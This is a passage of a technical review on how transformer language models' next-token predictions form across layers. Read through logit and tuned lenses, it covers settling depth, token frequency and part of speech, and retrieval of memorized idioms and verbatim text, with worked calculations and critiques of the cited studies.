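Ten randomly chosen sub-updates from the same layer scored between −0.2 and 0.2. In GPT-2, a promoted token gets a strong push from a few large sub-updates and a clear gain on average. A displaced token gets pushes of similar size in both directions that nearly cancel. It seems to lose first place mainly because another token overtakes it, not because the layer pushes it down. Geva and colleagues call this a promotion mechanism.

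In a 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues found that a feed-forward step usually left the top token unchanged. When the top token did change, the new one was rarely the token that the step's own output ranked first. They conjectured that the step might "veto" the leading token and so let another candidate through. But a step that only raises logits can produce the same pattern. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 10.0, "dog" 9.5 and "horse" 2.0, and the step adds 0.1, 1.2 and 4.0 to them. "Dog" now leads with 10.7, ahead of "cat" with 10.1 and "horse" with 6.0, even though the step added most to "horse".

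The evidence for promotion has gaps. The ten largest sub-updates typically make up only about 5% of the total size of a layer's sub-updates, so thousands of smaller ones could together lower a displaced token without showing up in the table. In WikiLM, the mean score of promoted tokens is also close to zero, so the only evidence left is the difference in the highest scores. More fundamentally, a near-zero score doesn't by itself prove that a token kept its standing, because only the differences between logits affect the ranking. Raising every other token by 2 has the same effect as lowering one token by 2.

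Geva and colleagues also found large sub-updates near the output (layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of WikiLM) that strongly lowered the leading token's score. By their count, about 49% of GPT-2's predictions and 35% of WikiLM's settle in those layers. The promotion account is therefore weakest in layers where many predictions settle.

*Darkness Visible* describes something similar in the last feed-forward step of the 12-layer GPT-2. Ten of its neurons mainly suppress wrong candidates. Switching them off raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.3%, while switching off five neurons that promote common words such as "the" and "in" raised it by 0.2%. Both effects are small, but they suggest that suppression matters more in this step than it would if the step only promoted candidates.

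The last layer can also change the top prediction to a word with a very different meaning. In the 2020 study, Geva and colleagues read 100 cases in which the last feed-forward step replaced the top token with a compromise candidate. The new word was distant in meaning in 66 cases, as when "people" became "same", and related in the other 34, as when "later" became "earlier".

### Counts in newer models

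In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 1 7B, a 32-layer model, while it completed a short Python function. A token needed 23.45 layers on average, or 0.73 of the network's depth. Even a perfect exit rule that required no computation itself could therefore have saved only about a quarter of the computation. Some tokens that look easy needed the most layers, such as the "for" that opened a loop, which needed all 32.

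The average of 23.45 comes from a single prompt, the first in the HumanEval coding benchmark, so it is more an example than a general estimate. It may also measure when the final prediction first appears rather than when it settles, because Elhoushi and colleagues color each token by the earliest layer that predicted it. The token "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, lost the top spot between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it, so it settled about 20 layers after it first appeared. If the average uses first appearances, the mean settling layer must be later than 23.45, because this token alone would raise it.

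Hu measured the settling layer directly in six open models with between 7 and 21 billion parameters. Each model continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning or movies, always choosing its top token. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in the other four models. If predictions settled evenly across the layers, the share would be 25%. The median settling depth in gpt-oss-20B was 0.87. In five of the six models, the mean was lower than the median, which indicates that a small group of tokens settled much earlier.

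These models often produced repetitive text. Llama-3.1-8B got stuck in a short cycle and used only 45 different tokens in a run of 2,048. A model may well settle early when it is copying a phrase it has just produced, which could explain why Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest share of late tokens. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20B settled the latest of the six even though 90% of its tokens in one run were repeats of earlier ones. Llama-3.1-8B is also the only one of the six without further training after pretraining, but one such model isn't enough to tell whether that made the difference.

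*Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) reports saturation events in Llama 3 too. This fits Hu's finding that many of Llama-3.1-8B's top predictions settle well before the final layer.

The GPT-2 table in *Darkness Visible* covers far more text, but its "first lock-in" column tracks the correct next token, not the model's final choice. Adding up the column shows that the correct token had ranked first at least once by the fifth of the 12 layers in 15.0% of positions, and by the ninth in 34.3%. It first reached the top rank at layer 1 in 6.2% of positions, at each of layers 2 to 7 in only 1% to 4%, and at each of layers 8 to 10 in about 6%. At the ninth layer, the correct token ranked first in only 29.7% of positions, so in another 4.6% it had ranked first at an earlier layer and then been displaced.

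The 2022 counts may overstate how late GPT-2's predictions settle. In the same table, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points in the last layer under the logit lens, but by only 1.7 points under the tuned lens. Part of the apparent late settling may therefore be a change in format that the tuned lens can correct for. These figures measure accuracy, not settling, so they don't show how much the 34.2% would fall with a tuned lens.

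The table below puts the counts side by side.

| Study | Model | Text | Lens | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues, 2020 | WikiLM, 16 layers | 4,000 Wikipedia passages | Output matrix applied directly | Agreement with final token | About a third in the bottom few layers |
| Geva and colleagues, 2022 | WikiLM, 16 layers | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | Output matrix applied directly | Settling | 45.7% in the last quarter |
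| Geva and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-2, 24 layers | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | Output matrix, normalization omitted in the formulas | Settling | 73.0% in the last quarter |
| Elhoushi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 1 7B, 32 layers | One coding prompt | Logit lens | Layers needed, probably first arrival | Mean of 23.45 layers |
| *Darkness Visible*, 2026 | GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | 204,800 Wikipedia tokens | Tuned lens | First arrival of the correct token | 46.9% at some layer |
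| Hu, 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Its own output, nine prompts | Logit lens | Settling | 33% in the last quarter |
| Hu, 2026 | gpt-oss-20B, 24 layers | Its own output, nine prompts | Logit lens | Settling | 85% in the last quarter |

The two rows from 2022 can be compared with each other, and so can Hu's two rows. Comparisons between the pairs are less exact, because Geva and colleagues used text written by people, while Hu's models continued their own output. Both pairs do use the same definition of settling, and Hu's threshold for a late token works out to exactly the last quarter of the layers in all six models. The remaining rows measure different things, so their percentages can't be compared with the settling figures.

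Though loose, the comparison shows that late settling is not limited to small, early models, because the 24-layer GPT-2's figure of 73.0% falls within the range of Hu's much larger models. The newer models fall both above and below GPT-2's figure, so there is no simple trend towards earlier or later settling.

### Why a lead might last

Jiang and colleagues propose a geometric reason why a token that has reached first place would stay there. They measured the cosine similarity between vectors at different layers. This measure depends only on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. In a vision transformer, an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as a language model, the average similarity was higher for layers that were closer together. Vectors near the end therefore pointed in nearly the same direction as the final one.

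To explain this, they assume that a trained transformer follows a geodesic, the shortest route for moving the whole collection of vectors from its starting arrangement to its final one. The idea comes from earlier work on residual networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Under this assumption, each vector moves in a straight line. With $x = \ell/L$ for the fraction of the network completed and $h_0$ for the vector that enters the first layer,

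$$h_\ell = (1-x)\,h_0 + x\,h_L.$$

Moving along this line brings the vector's direction steadily closer to that of $h_L$. Let $a$ be the length of $h_0$ in the direction of $h_L$ (negative if it points away), and $p$ its length at right angles to $h_L$. The angle $\theta$ between $h_\ell$ and $h_L$ satisfies

$$\cot\theta = \frac{a + \frac{x}{1-x}\lVert h_L\rVert}{p}.$$

The fraction $x/(1-x)$ grows with every layer, so $\cot\theta$ grows and the angle shrinks. Jiang and colleagues prove this for starting and final vectors of length 1, but the formula holds for any lengths.

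The next step links similarity to probability and requires a further assumption, neural collapse. This is a state that image classifiers can approach late in training. The final vectors of all pictures in a class become nearly identical, and each class's row in the output matrix points in the same direction as its vectors. The rows of different classes also spread out as far as possible, with the same angle between every pair. If a vector turns towards its final direction without changing length, it then also turns towards the winner's row, and the winner's logit rises by some amount $\delta$. With $K$ classes, the geometry requires each rival's logit to fall by $\delta/(K-1)$. The gap to every rival therefore grows by

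$$\delta + \frac{\delta}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\delta.$$

With three classes, for example, if the winning class gains 1, the other two each lose 0.5, and the gap between the winning class and each of them widens by 1.5. The winning class's probability rises at every layer, and once that class ranks first, it stays first.

Neural collapse is needed for the claim about probability, but a straight path is enough to make a lead last. The raw lead over a rival, $d_v \cdot h_\ell$ in the notation of the first section, changes linearly along a straight line. If the raw lead is $g_0$ at the start and $g_L$ at the end, then

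$$\text{raw lead at } x = (1-x)\,g_0 + x\,g_L.$$

A linear function can cross zero only once, so the winner overtakes each rival at most once and never falls behind again. First arrival and settling would then always happen at the same layer. Under the formula, a token that starts 3 behind its rival and finishes 1 ahead takes the lead three quarters of the way through the network, or halfway through if it finishes 3 ahead. On this account, we would expect late settling when the final lead is small compared with the initial deficit.

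Real networks do not follow this straight path. In the Llama 1 trace, "range" was the top prediction by layer 7 but lost first place at layer 22, which is impossible on such a path. Equal steps along a straight path would also require every layer to add the same update, but Geva and colleagues found that the last layers affect the leading token quite differently from the earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the geodesic assumption may not hold exactly and that similarity may not rise at every layer for some inputs.

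Neural collapse is even harder to apply to language models. Placing $K$ rows at the required equal angles takes $K-1$ dimensions. The vision transformer has 384 dimensions, more than enough for ten image classes, but Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens and only 4,096 dimensions, so its rows can't have this arrangement. Two passages with the same most likely next word can also have very different runners-up, which is a reason for their final vectors to stay apart.

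The experiments support a link between similarity across layers and early settling, but they do not establish that similarity causes it. Vision transformers with higher similarity between layers had more early saturation events. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 with a loss that applied the shared output step after every layer, and both similarity and early settling increased. But that loss directly rewards each layer for giving the right answer, so it could produce earlier settling even if similarity plays no part. When they instead added similarity itself to the training loss of a vision transformer, similarity and the accuracy of the intermediate layers rose only slightly.

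## Token frequency, word class and position in an answer

A count over a whole text combines tokens as different as "the" and "Liberty". In a 2025 paper, revised in March 2026, Gupta and colleagues grouped predictions by how common the token is, its part of speech and its position in a factual answer. They used four open models: GPT2-XL (2019), Pythia-6.9B (2023), Llama2-7B (2023) and Llama3-8B (2024). They read each layer with the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues had published. Their multiple-choice experiments are covered under "Harder examples and later settling".

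### Common tokens lead the early layers

Gupta and colleagues ranked each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in English Wikipedia and divided it into four buckets.

| Bucket | Number of tokens | Share of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Most common tokens | 10 | 23–25% |
| Next most common | 90 | 16–20% |
| Next most common | 900 | 16–21% |
| All others | Tens of thousands | 35–40% |

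They then cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random word boundaries and gave the model the text before the cut. This text was at least 15 characters long and could span several sentences. After each layer, they recorded which bucket the top-1 prediction came from.

In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first after layer 1 for more than 75% of prompts, but the model's final prediction was one of these tokens for only 33%. In Llama3-8B, the share fell from 57% to 30%. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common ranked first for about 10% of prompts in the early layers and for roughly four times as many at the final layer.

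When one of the ten most common tokens ranked first after layer 1, the final prediction was different about 80% of the time in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. For tokens outside the 100 most common, it was different close to 100% of the time. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". In their account, the early layers guess from corpus statistics because they have gathered too little context to do better, and later layers replace these guesses with tokens that fit the passage.

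### What a match at layer 1 can mean

Early layers' preference for common tokens does not by itself show that common tokens settle early. Suppose every early layer ranked "the" first. For prompts where the model's final prediction is "the", the middle layers might still rank another token first, with "the" returning to the top only near the end.

The Pythia-6.9B figures allow a rough calculation. About 75 of every 100 prompts have one of the ten most common tokens in first place after layer 1, and about 20% of those predictions match the final one:

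$$0.75 \times 0.20 = 0.15.$$

For about 15 of the 100 prompts, the top token at layer 1 is a very common token that is also the final prediction. The final prediction is one of the ten common tokens for 33 prompts, so nearly half of these predictions are already ranked first at layer 1. The same calculation for Llama3-8B gives about 11 of 100 prompts, or 38% of its common final predictions. Common tokens therefore match the final prediction early much more often than rare ones, which almost never remain the top prediction when they rank first at layer 1.

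Some of these matches may not last, so at most 15% of prompts settle at layer 1 on one of the ten tokens.

"The" makes up 4–5% of the corpus and is Pythia-6.9B's most frequent final prediction. If the model overuses it as much as it overuses the ten tokens as a group, a readout that ranked "the" first for every prompt would match the final prediction about 6% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because every prompt ends at a word boundary and "the" can only start a new word. Even so, the 20% match rate among the common guesses is about three times the 6% estimate, so the layer-1 readout evidently uses some information from the prompt.

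A prediction that settles early may be based on as little as the previous word. After "because of", "the" is a good guess from "of" alone, and it will sometimes also be the final prediction. A prediction that settles at layer 1 can therefore be a default guess that later layers didn't replace, so its early settling doesn't show that the model had processed the rest of the passage by then.

### Why the two lenses disagree

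The pattern reverses under the logit lens. Gupta and colleagues found that most of its early-layer predictions are tokens outside the 1,000 most common, while the ten most common tokens are a minority. They attribute this to the logit lens reading early-layer vectors poorly, and to the large number of rare tokens. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, such as Pythia's, a readout that picked tokens at random would choose one outside the top 1,000 98% of the time. The logit-lens result is therefore weak evidence that early layers favor rare tokens.

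The tuned lens has the opposite problem, because it can produce common tokens without any information from the model. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) explains that, with no context, the best prediction gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency, and that a bias term in the output layer can encode those frequencies by itself. The tuned lens's learned shift, $b_\ell$, could do much the same.

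Suppose that the vector at some layer contained no usable information about the next token. The lens would then have to give the same distribution, $q$, for every prompt. If $p_x$ is the model's final distribution for prompt $x$, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q)\right] = \text{constant} - \sum_v \bar p(v)\log q(v), \qquad \bar p(v) = \mathbb{E}_x[p_x(v)].$$

The loss is smallest when $q = \bar p$, the average of the model's final predictions. A very common token has the highest probability in that average, so it would rank first for every prompt, regardless of the vector.

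Gupta and colleagues ran two tests to check whether the lens creates the frequency effect. In one, they averaged each token's probability over many prompts. The tuned lens's averages matched the final layer's, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. They conclude that the tuned lens does not add extra probability to common tokens.

But a lens that ignored the vector and always gave $\bar p$ would pass this test perfectly. Belrose and colleagues define an unbiased lens by the same match in average probabilities, and training pushes the lens towards it. Two layers can give a token the same average probability but rank it first at different rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose "the" has a 7% probability for every prompt at an early layer, more than any other token, so it always ranks first. At the last layer, it has a 70% probability for one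 prompt in ten and almost none for the others. The average is 7% in both cases, but "the" ranks first ten times as often at the early layer.

In the other, stronger test, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B after reducing the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, which gave it about as much influence as a token ranked between 101 and 1,000 by frequency. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, and tokens from the 101–1,000 bucket appeared far less often. The lens's frequent early predictions of "the" are therefore not simply due to the word's dominance of the loss.

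However, the nine other most common tokens still had their full influence, and what the lens learns from them may also raise "the". One vector can affect many common words together. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that removing the learned bias in the final LayerNorm made common words less likely and rare words more likely, although the effect was weaker in larger models. A LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, where the output bias correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Without this bias, the median rank of the model's final top prediction at the earliest layer worsened from 43 to 910 under the logit lens. The post used only 60 prompts, so it adds only minor support.

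Llama3-8B's early predictions also favor common tokens, even though the Llama models have no bias in their final normalization. A bias in the final normalization therefore can't explain the whole effect, but the shift that the tuned lens adds still could.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that a fault in the lens should appear at every layer, since the same loss is used to train it at each one, whereas common tokens dominate the predictions only in the early layers. This isn't decisive either, because a lens would predict the average only where the vector contains little other useful information, which is most likely in the early layers. A more direct test would train a lens with only the shift, so that its predictions couldn't depend on the vector, and compare its top predictions with those of the full tuned lens.

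The tests don't show whether early vectors actively favor common tokens or contain too little information for the lens to do much better than the average. The 20% match rate suggests that they contain at least some information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that the tuned lens is designed to show what a model is likely to predict, which may differ from what it is computing at that layer.

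*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested both lenses as ways to choose the layer at which to add a vector to the residual stream to change a model's output. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens picked the best layer, or nearly the best, in four of five groups of tasks, while the tuned lens did so in only one. For analogies, the best layer was 24, but the tuned lens picked layer 21, where adding the vector had only 8% of the effect it had at layer 24. The test favors the logit lens to some extent, because the added vectors work in the same coordinates that it reads. Even so, the results show that the layer where an answer first appears under the tuned lens may not be the layer where the model uses it.

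### Function words before content words

Gupta and colleagues next looked at which kinds of word rank first at early layers. They labelled the part of speech of each model's final prediction with the language-processing software spaCy, and recorded the first layer at which that token ranked first. Determiners, such as "the" and "a", reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early, while adjectives, verbs and nouns reached it much closer to layer 20.

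These figures give the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranks first, which makes common words seem to settle especially early. If early layers rank "the" first for many prompts, a prompt whose final prediction is "the" can match it at layer 1 by chance, even if other tokens lead for the next 15 layers.

Gupta and colleagues also plotted settling layers and found the same order, with function words and punctuation before content words. This is better evidence than the main result for function words settling earlier, but the averages of 5 and 20 still describe first arrival, not settling. Early exit also worked better for function words in their tests, which are covered in "What the layers after settling still do".

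Part of speech and frequency overlap heavily, because a few very common words account for most uses of determiners and prepositions. The difference in depth could therefore come from the words' grammatical role, their frequency, or both. Comparing rare function words, such as "whereas", with common nouns, such as "time", would help separate these explanations.

In *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, Rathi (2026) found a similar order in Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer model. The average "saturation layer" was 21.9 for conjunctions, about 25 for determiners and prepositions, about 27 for nouns and verbs, and 27.9 for proper nouns. The text was 2,500 sentences of news, science, stories, social media posts and code. The order was similar in the four types other than code, with rank correlations of 0.735 to 0.975.

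Rathi used the logit lens to track the rank of the *correct* next word, which may differ from the model's prediction. A word counted as saturating at the first layer where its rank stayed exactly the same for five layers, or at the last layer if that never happened. Despite the name, this is not the settling layer, because the rank could be 1 or 3,000 and could change again afterwards.

This definition makes words that the model predicts correctly appear to settle earlier. A word ranked first can easily stay there, but a word ranked 3,000th will move if the score of almost any similarly ranked token changes. Determiners did not rank first at any layer in 32.6% of cases, compared with 81.4% for verbs. Much of the difference between word classes may therefore reflect how often the model predicts each class correctly.

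The default value also has a large effect. If the saturation layer is the start of the five-layer run, it can't be later than layer 24. An average of 27.9 then means that at least 97% of the proper nouns never held a stable rank and were assigned the default of 28. On the other hand, Rathi left out tokens that saturated before layer 10 because the logit lens is unreliable there. This probably removed more function words than content words and made the gap between them look smaller.

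In another of the project's measurements, which does not use the five-layer rule, the logits of function words rose most at layers 5 to 10 and those of content words at layers 12 to 18. Function words again came first, although most of layers 5 to 10 lie in the part of the network that Rathi considers unreliable.

The same analysis of GPT-2 gave similar profiles for 11 parts of speech, with an average cosine similarity of 0.897. Rathi concludes that the order is a property of transformers in general, but two small models are not enough to establish that. The project also uses an unusual measure, so it is better treated as modest support for Gupta and colleagues than as independent confirmation.

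The layer numbers in the two studies also can't be compared directly, because the studies use different definitions and lenses. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that answers emerge earlier under the tuned lens.

### The first token of an answer arrives latest

Factual answers make it possible to compare harder and easier tokens without comparing "the" with nouns. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model has to recall the place to predict "New", but "York" and "City" are much easier to predict once "New" is there. Gupta and colleagues used questions of this kind from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts, and analysed answers of one, two or three tokens, keeping only those the model got right.

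The average first arrivals for Pythia-6.9B were as follows.

| Token | Average first arrival (of 32 layers) | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | About 15 | 1,397 |
| First of three | About 27 | 409 |
| Second of three | About 20 | 846 |
| Third of three | About 12 | 924 |

The first token of a longer answer also arrived latest in Llama3-8B, at around layer 25, compared with layer 20 for one-token answers. In Pythia-6.9B, even the third token arrived well after the average determiner. An early preference for the ten most common tokens can't explain why a word such as "City" would arrive before "New", so these results support a link between depth and ease of prediction. Frequency could still explain part of the difference, because later positions may contain more common fragments or punctuation marks than first positions.

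The prompt counts differ between token positions, so the averages cover different sets of answers. The difference is even larger for two-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, with 353 prompts for the first token and 2,085 for the second. Most of the second tokens must therefore come from answers whose first token is not in the comparison. Presumably the prompt already contained the correct first token, so the model could complete "New" with "York" even if it would not have produced "New" itself.

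This difference in samples probably doesn't create the gap. The first-token average includes only answers that the model began correctly, which are likely to be the easier ones. If predictions of easier tokens settle at earlier layers, this selection should lower the first-token average, yet that average is still the highest. Comparing positions within the same answers would still be cleaner, especially for GPT2-XL, which had only 98 prompts for the first of three tokens.

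The difference between one-token answers and the first token of longer ones is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues suggest that starting a longer answer may require the model to predict the rest of it too. But tokenizers tend to keep common names whole and split rare ones, so the difference may instead reflect how common the answers are.

They also repeated the analysis for wrong answers, using Gemini 2.5 to decide whether a response stated a fact and where that fact ended. The second token of a two-token answer still arrived at an earlier layer than the first in all four models, as did the third token of a three-token answer. But longer answers no longer required more layers than one-token answers, so their late start depends on keeping only correct answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that wrong facts may take less effort to recall.

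## Memorized sequences

A model can answer a factual question correctly from memory or by guessing, for example by inferring a Spanish-speaking country of birth from a Spanish name. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) looked for prompts that leave less room for guessing.

The prompts used to test for memorized sequences must meet two criteria. Each prompt must have only one correct continuation, whatever text surrounds it, and the whole prompt must be needed to determine that continuation. "To get there fast, you can take this" fails the first criterion because "road", "train" and "advice" all fit. "It's raining cats and" fails the second because "cats" alone suggests "dogs". "Make a mountain out of a" meets both, so a model that continues it with "molehill" has probably learned the whole phrase.

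Haviv and colleagues collected English idioms from three datasets and a website, and cut off the last word of each. They discarded idioms shorter than four words, idioms that several language models could complete from a fragment, and idioms whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier one. These filters removed 55.7% of the collection. The remaining 814 idioms, which average 4.7 words, make up the IDIOMEM dataset.

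Haviv and colleagues tested GPT-2 Medium (24 layers), GPT-2 Large (36 layers) and two sizes of BERT, an older type of model that fills in a masked word. They counted an idiom as memorized if the model correctly predicted the first token of the missing word. By this test, GPT-2 Medium had memorized 364 idioms and GPT-2 Large 392. For each model, they compared the memorized idioms with those it failed to complete and with Wikipedia prompts of similar length. They multiplied the vector at each layer by the output matrix, recorded the rank and probability of the token that the model finally predicted, and averaged these over each set.

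### First rank, then probability

In GPT-2 Large, the mean token rank for memorized idioms, with 0 as first place, started at about 3,000 and fell until layer 20, while the mean probability stayed below 0.1. The probability then rose steeply. Haviv and colleagues call these two phases candidate promotion and confidence boosting. The final probability was above 0.6 in all four models, compared with about 0.2 for the other idioms and the Wikipedia prompts, where the phases were less distinct. Haviv and colleagues conclude that models retrieve memorized information in their early layers.

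The two phases don't require the layers to change what they do, because softmax can turn a steady gain in logits into a sudden rise in probability. Suppose that a token's logit is higher than that of each of $N$ equal rivals by $g$. Its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-g}}.$$

If a token has 50,000 equal rivals and its lead over them grows by 0.5 at every layer, it ranks first from layer 1, but its probability is still below 0.1 at layer 17 and reaches 0.66 at layer 23. Real rivals are not equal, but the example shows that a prediction can settle long before its probability is high. A token with a final probability of only 0.2 would never show the steep rise, so part of the difference between the sets may reflect how confident the final predictions are.

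### Whether memorized idioms settle early

The study doesn't measure settling layers, so it doesn't show that memorized text settles early. If a mean rank near 0 meant that the tokens had settled, they would have done so by layer 20 of 36, which is already 56% of the way through GPT-2 Large. That would still be earlier than the average of 82% implied by Geva and colleagues' counts for the 24-layer GPT-2.

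A mean rank of 2 could mean that 99 of 100 tokens rank first (rank 0) and one has rank 200, or that all 100 have rank 2. The mean shows that most tokens rank first only when it is well below 1. At a mean of 0.1, at least 90% must rank first. On a plot whose axis runs into the thousands, a mean of 20 would look almost the same as 0. A token that ranks first at one layer may also drop to a lower rank before the last layer.

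Memorized idioms don't appear to have an early advantage in starting rank either. In GPT-2 Medium, their predicted tokens began at a mean rank of about 6,000, compared with 3,000 for non-memorized predictions. In GPT-2 Large, the mean ranks were 3,000 and 1,500. Token frequency explains little of this difference, because it correlated only weakly with starting rank in every model. Haviv and colleagues suggest that early layers can use common word pairs to promote ordinary predictions, while predicting an idiom requires the whole prompt.

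Individual idioms also differ widely from these averages. When Haviv and colleagues grouped GPT-2 Medium's memorized idioms by how their predictions developed, 55% were in a group that started near the top of the ranking. If that group started close to rank 0, the other 45% must have started at about 13,000 on average for the overall mean to be 6,000. The steep fall in mean rank therefore comes mostly from fewer than half of the idioms.

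Haviv and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell memorized idioms from the others. The table gives their accuracy in percent, where chance is 50%.

| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks across the layers | 63.2 | 59.5 | 73.3 | 64.5 |
| Probabilities across the layers | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 77.6 |
| Probability at the last layer only | 79.5 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 74.2 |
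| Token identities | 58.0 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 71.6 |

In GPT-2 Large, the ranks were barely more useful than knowing which tokens were involved, and using the probabilities from all layers gained less than one point over using only the last layer's. Much of the difference between memorized and other idioms is therefore in the model's final confidence. But the test may underestimate the information in the ranks, because a linear classifier treats a move from rank 4,000 to 3,000 as a thousand times larger than one from 1 to 0, even though only the second changes the top token.

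### What counts as memorized

The difference in confidence comes partly from how the study chose its prompts. For the memorized set, it chose idioms that the model completed correctly, and correct predictions tend to be more confident. Wikipedia prompts of four or five words often have many reasonable continuations, so the model is unlikely to give any one of them a high probability, even if it has seen the passage. A better control would use prompts that produce equally confident predictions without a memorized phrase, such as a list whose next item the model can copy from earlier in the prompt.

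Haviv and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have used memory even when its completion is wrong. In *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), Kim, Shin and colleagues used a similar last-word test on idioms in six languages and also asked models to choose each idiom's meaning from five options. GPT-4o chose correctly for 96.4% of the English idioms it could complete and 90.4% of those it couldn't. It may have worked out some meanings from the words, but the 90.4% score suggests that it knows many of the idioms classed as "unmemorized".

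A correct completion doesn't prove memorization. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that a language model could complete word for word and trained a new model on data with every exact copy removed. The new model could still complete a significant share of the sequences. Haviv and colleagues' filters make it less likely that a model completes an idiom without having memorized it, but they can't rule this out.

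### Removing parts of the computation

Haviv and colleagues also tested how much different layers contribute by interfering with GPT-2 Medium as it completed 100 memorized idioms. They zeroed out either the ten largest feed-forward sub-updates in each layer or all the others, in up to three consecutive layers at a time.

Removing the smaller sub-updates in layer 1 changed the prediction for all 100 idioms. Removing them in layers 2 to 4 lowered the correct token's rank by about 60 places on average. The effect fell sharply over the first ten layers. From layer 11 onward, removing them rarely changed the top token, although it could still reduce that token's probability by up to 33%.

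These results show that memorized completions depend heavily on early layers, but not that they settle there. All 100 test prompts were memorized idioms, so the experiment can't show whether other predictions depend on the same layers as much. Changing an early layer also changes the input to every later layer. A token with a large final lead can stay first after losing the contribution of three late layers, even if it didn't take the lead until a fourth late layer.

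### Facts

The two phases also appeared in facts that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly. Haviv and colleagues tested the model on 17,855 statements from LAMA-UHN, a dataset that leaves out facts that are easy to guess from a name. The model completed 786 correctly. For these, the probability began to rise quickly once the predicted token ranked near the top, at layer 16 of 24. This depth is broadly similar to Gupta and colleagues' averages for the first arrival of one-token answers.

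For facts, unlike idioms, the probability of the measured token fell from 0.62 to 0.21 over the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues attribute this drop to facts having several acceptable continuations. They manually checked 100 statements and found more than one acceptable continuation among the top five tokens for 82 of them. The measured token was still the model's final choice, so a token's probability can drop sharply near the output while it remains the top prediction.

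### Repeated phrases and false labels

An image classifier that has memorized a false label for a picture of a ship typically switches to that label only near the output, whereas language models retrieve idioms early. The networks have memorized different kinds of thing. The classifier has learned from thousands of similar pictures to answer "ship", and it has to override that rule for one example. The idiom "crying over spilt milk" also competes with a rule, since water, wine and juice can be spilt too. But "milk" presumably almost always followed "crying over spilt" in the training data, so the model can stay consistent with that data by using the whole phrase instead of just the last word or two.

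Dankers and Titov's experiment with false labels in text classification is a closer match to the image experiment. As well as replacing layers, they tracked where the mislabelled examples lay between their original class and their assigned class. Let $c_b$ be the average vector of the original class at a layer, $c_a$ that of the assigned class, and $\bar h$ the average of the mislabelled examples. Their position on the line between the classes is

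$$t = \frac{(\bar h - c_b)\cdot(c_a - c_b)}{\lVert c_a - c_b\rVert^2}.$$

A $t$ of 0 places them at the original class, and a $t$ of 1 places them at the assigned class. Dankers and Titov define the crossing as the first layer where $t$ exceeds 0.5, which means the average is closer to the assigned class. The crossing resembles first arrival, but it describes the average of a group rather than a single prediction.

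The examples moved gradually from the first layers onward, and the timing of the crossing depended on the task. In topic classification, the crossing came late, although the classes separated early. In several tasks that require closer reading, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the crossing came early, although the classes separated late.

The crossing also tended to come later when a model generalized better. Dankers and Titov measured generalization as the share of training examples for which the model, when not trained on them, gave the correct label a higher probability than chance. Across all models and tasks, the rank correlation between this measure and the crossing was 0.75. This fits the image results, because a network that easily recognizes a ship has a strong prediction to override. However, there were only 12 tasks, and other differences between them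 could explain the correlation.

Dankers and Titov tested which layers mattered by replacing half of a network with layers trained on the original labels. Replacing the bottom six of 12 layers stopped the mislabelled examples from moving to the assigned class in every task, while replacing the top six had a similar effect in only a few. They explain that an early intervention acts before the vectors have moved far. The same could be true of Haviv and colleagues' experiment, where early layers may be essential to an answer that becomes the top prediction only much later.

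### Text copied word for word

Newer studies examine training passages that a model can reproduce exactly. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested 20 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 32 tokens of training text and counted the passage as memorized if all of the next 32 tokens matched, and as unmemorized if none did. With the logit lens, the probability rose slowly and then jumped in the later layers for both kinds of text. It was often more than 0.5 higher for memorized tokens, which became highly predictable well before the final layer.

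Any token with a probability above 0.5 must rank first. If the mean probability at a layer is $m$, then a fraction of at least $2m-1$ of the tokens must rank first, or 60% when the mean is 0.8. But a token with a low probability can also rank first, so we can't tell from the curves when either kind of text settles. Comparing perfect completions with complete failures again mixes memory with confidence. The kind of text may also matter, since code and other highly structured text made up 75.1% of the sequences memorized by the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

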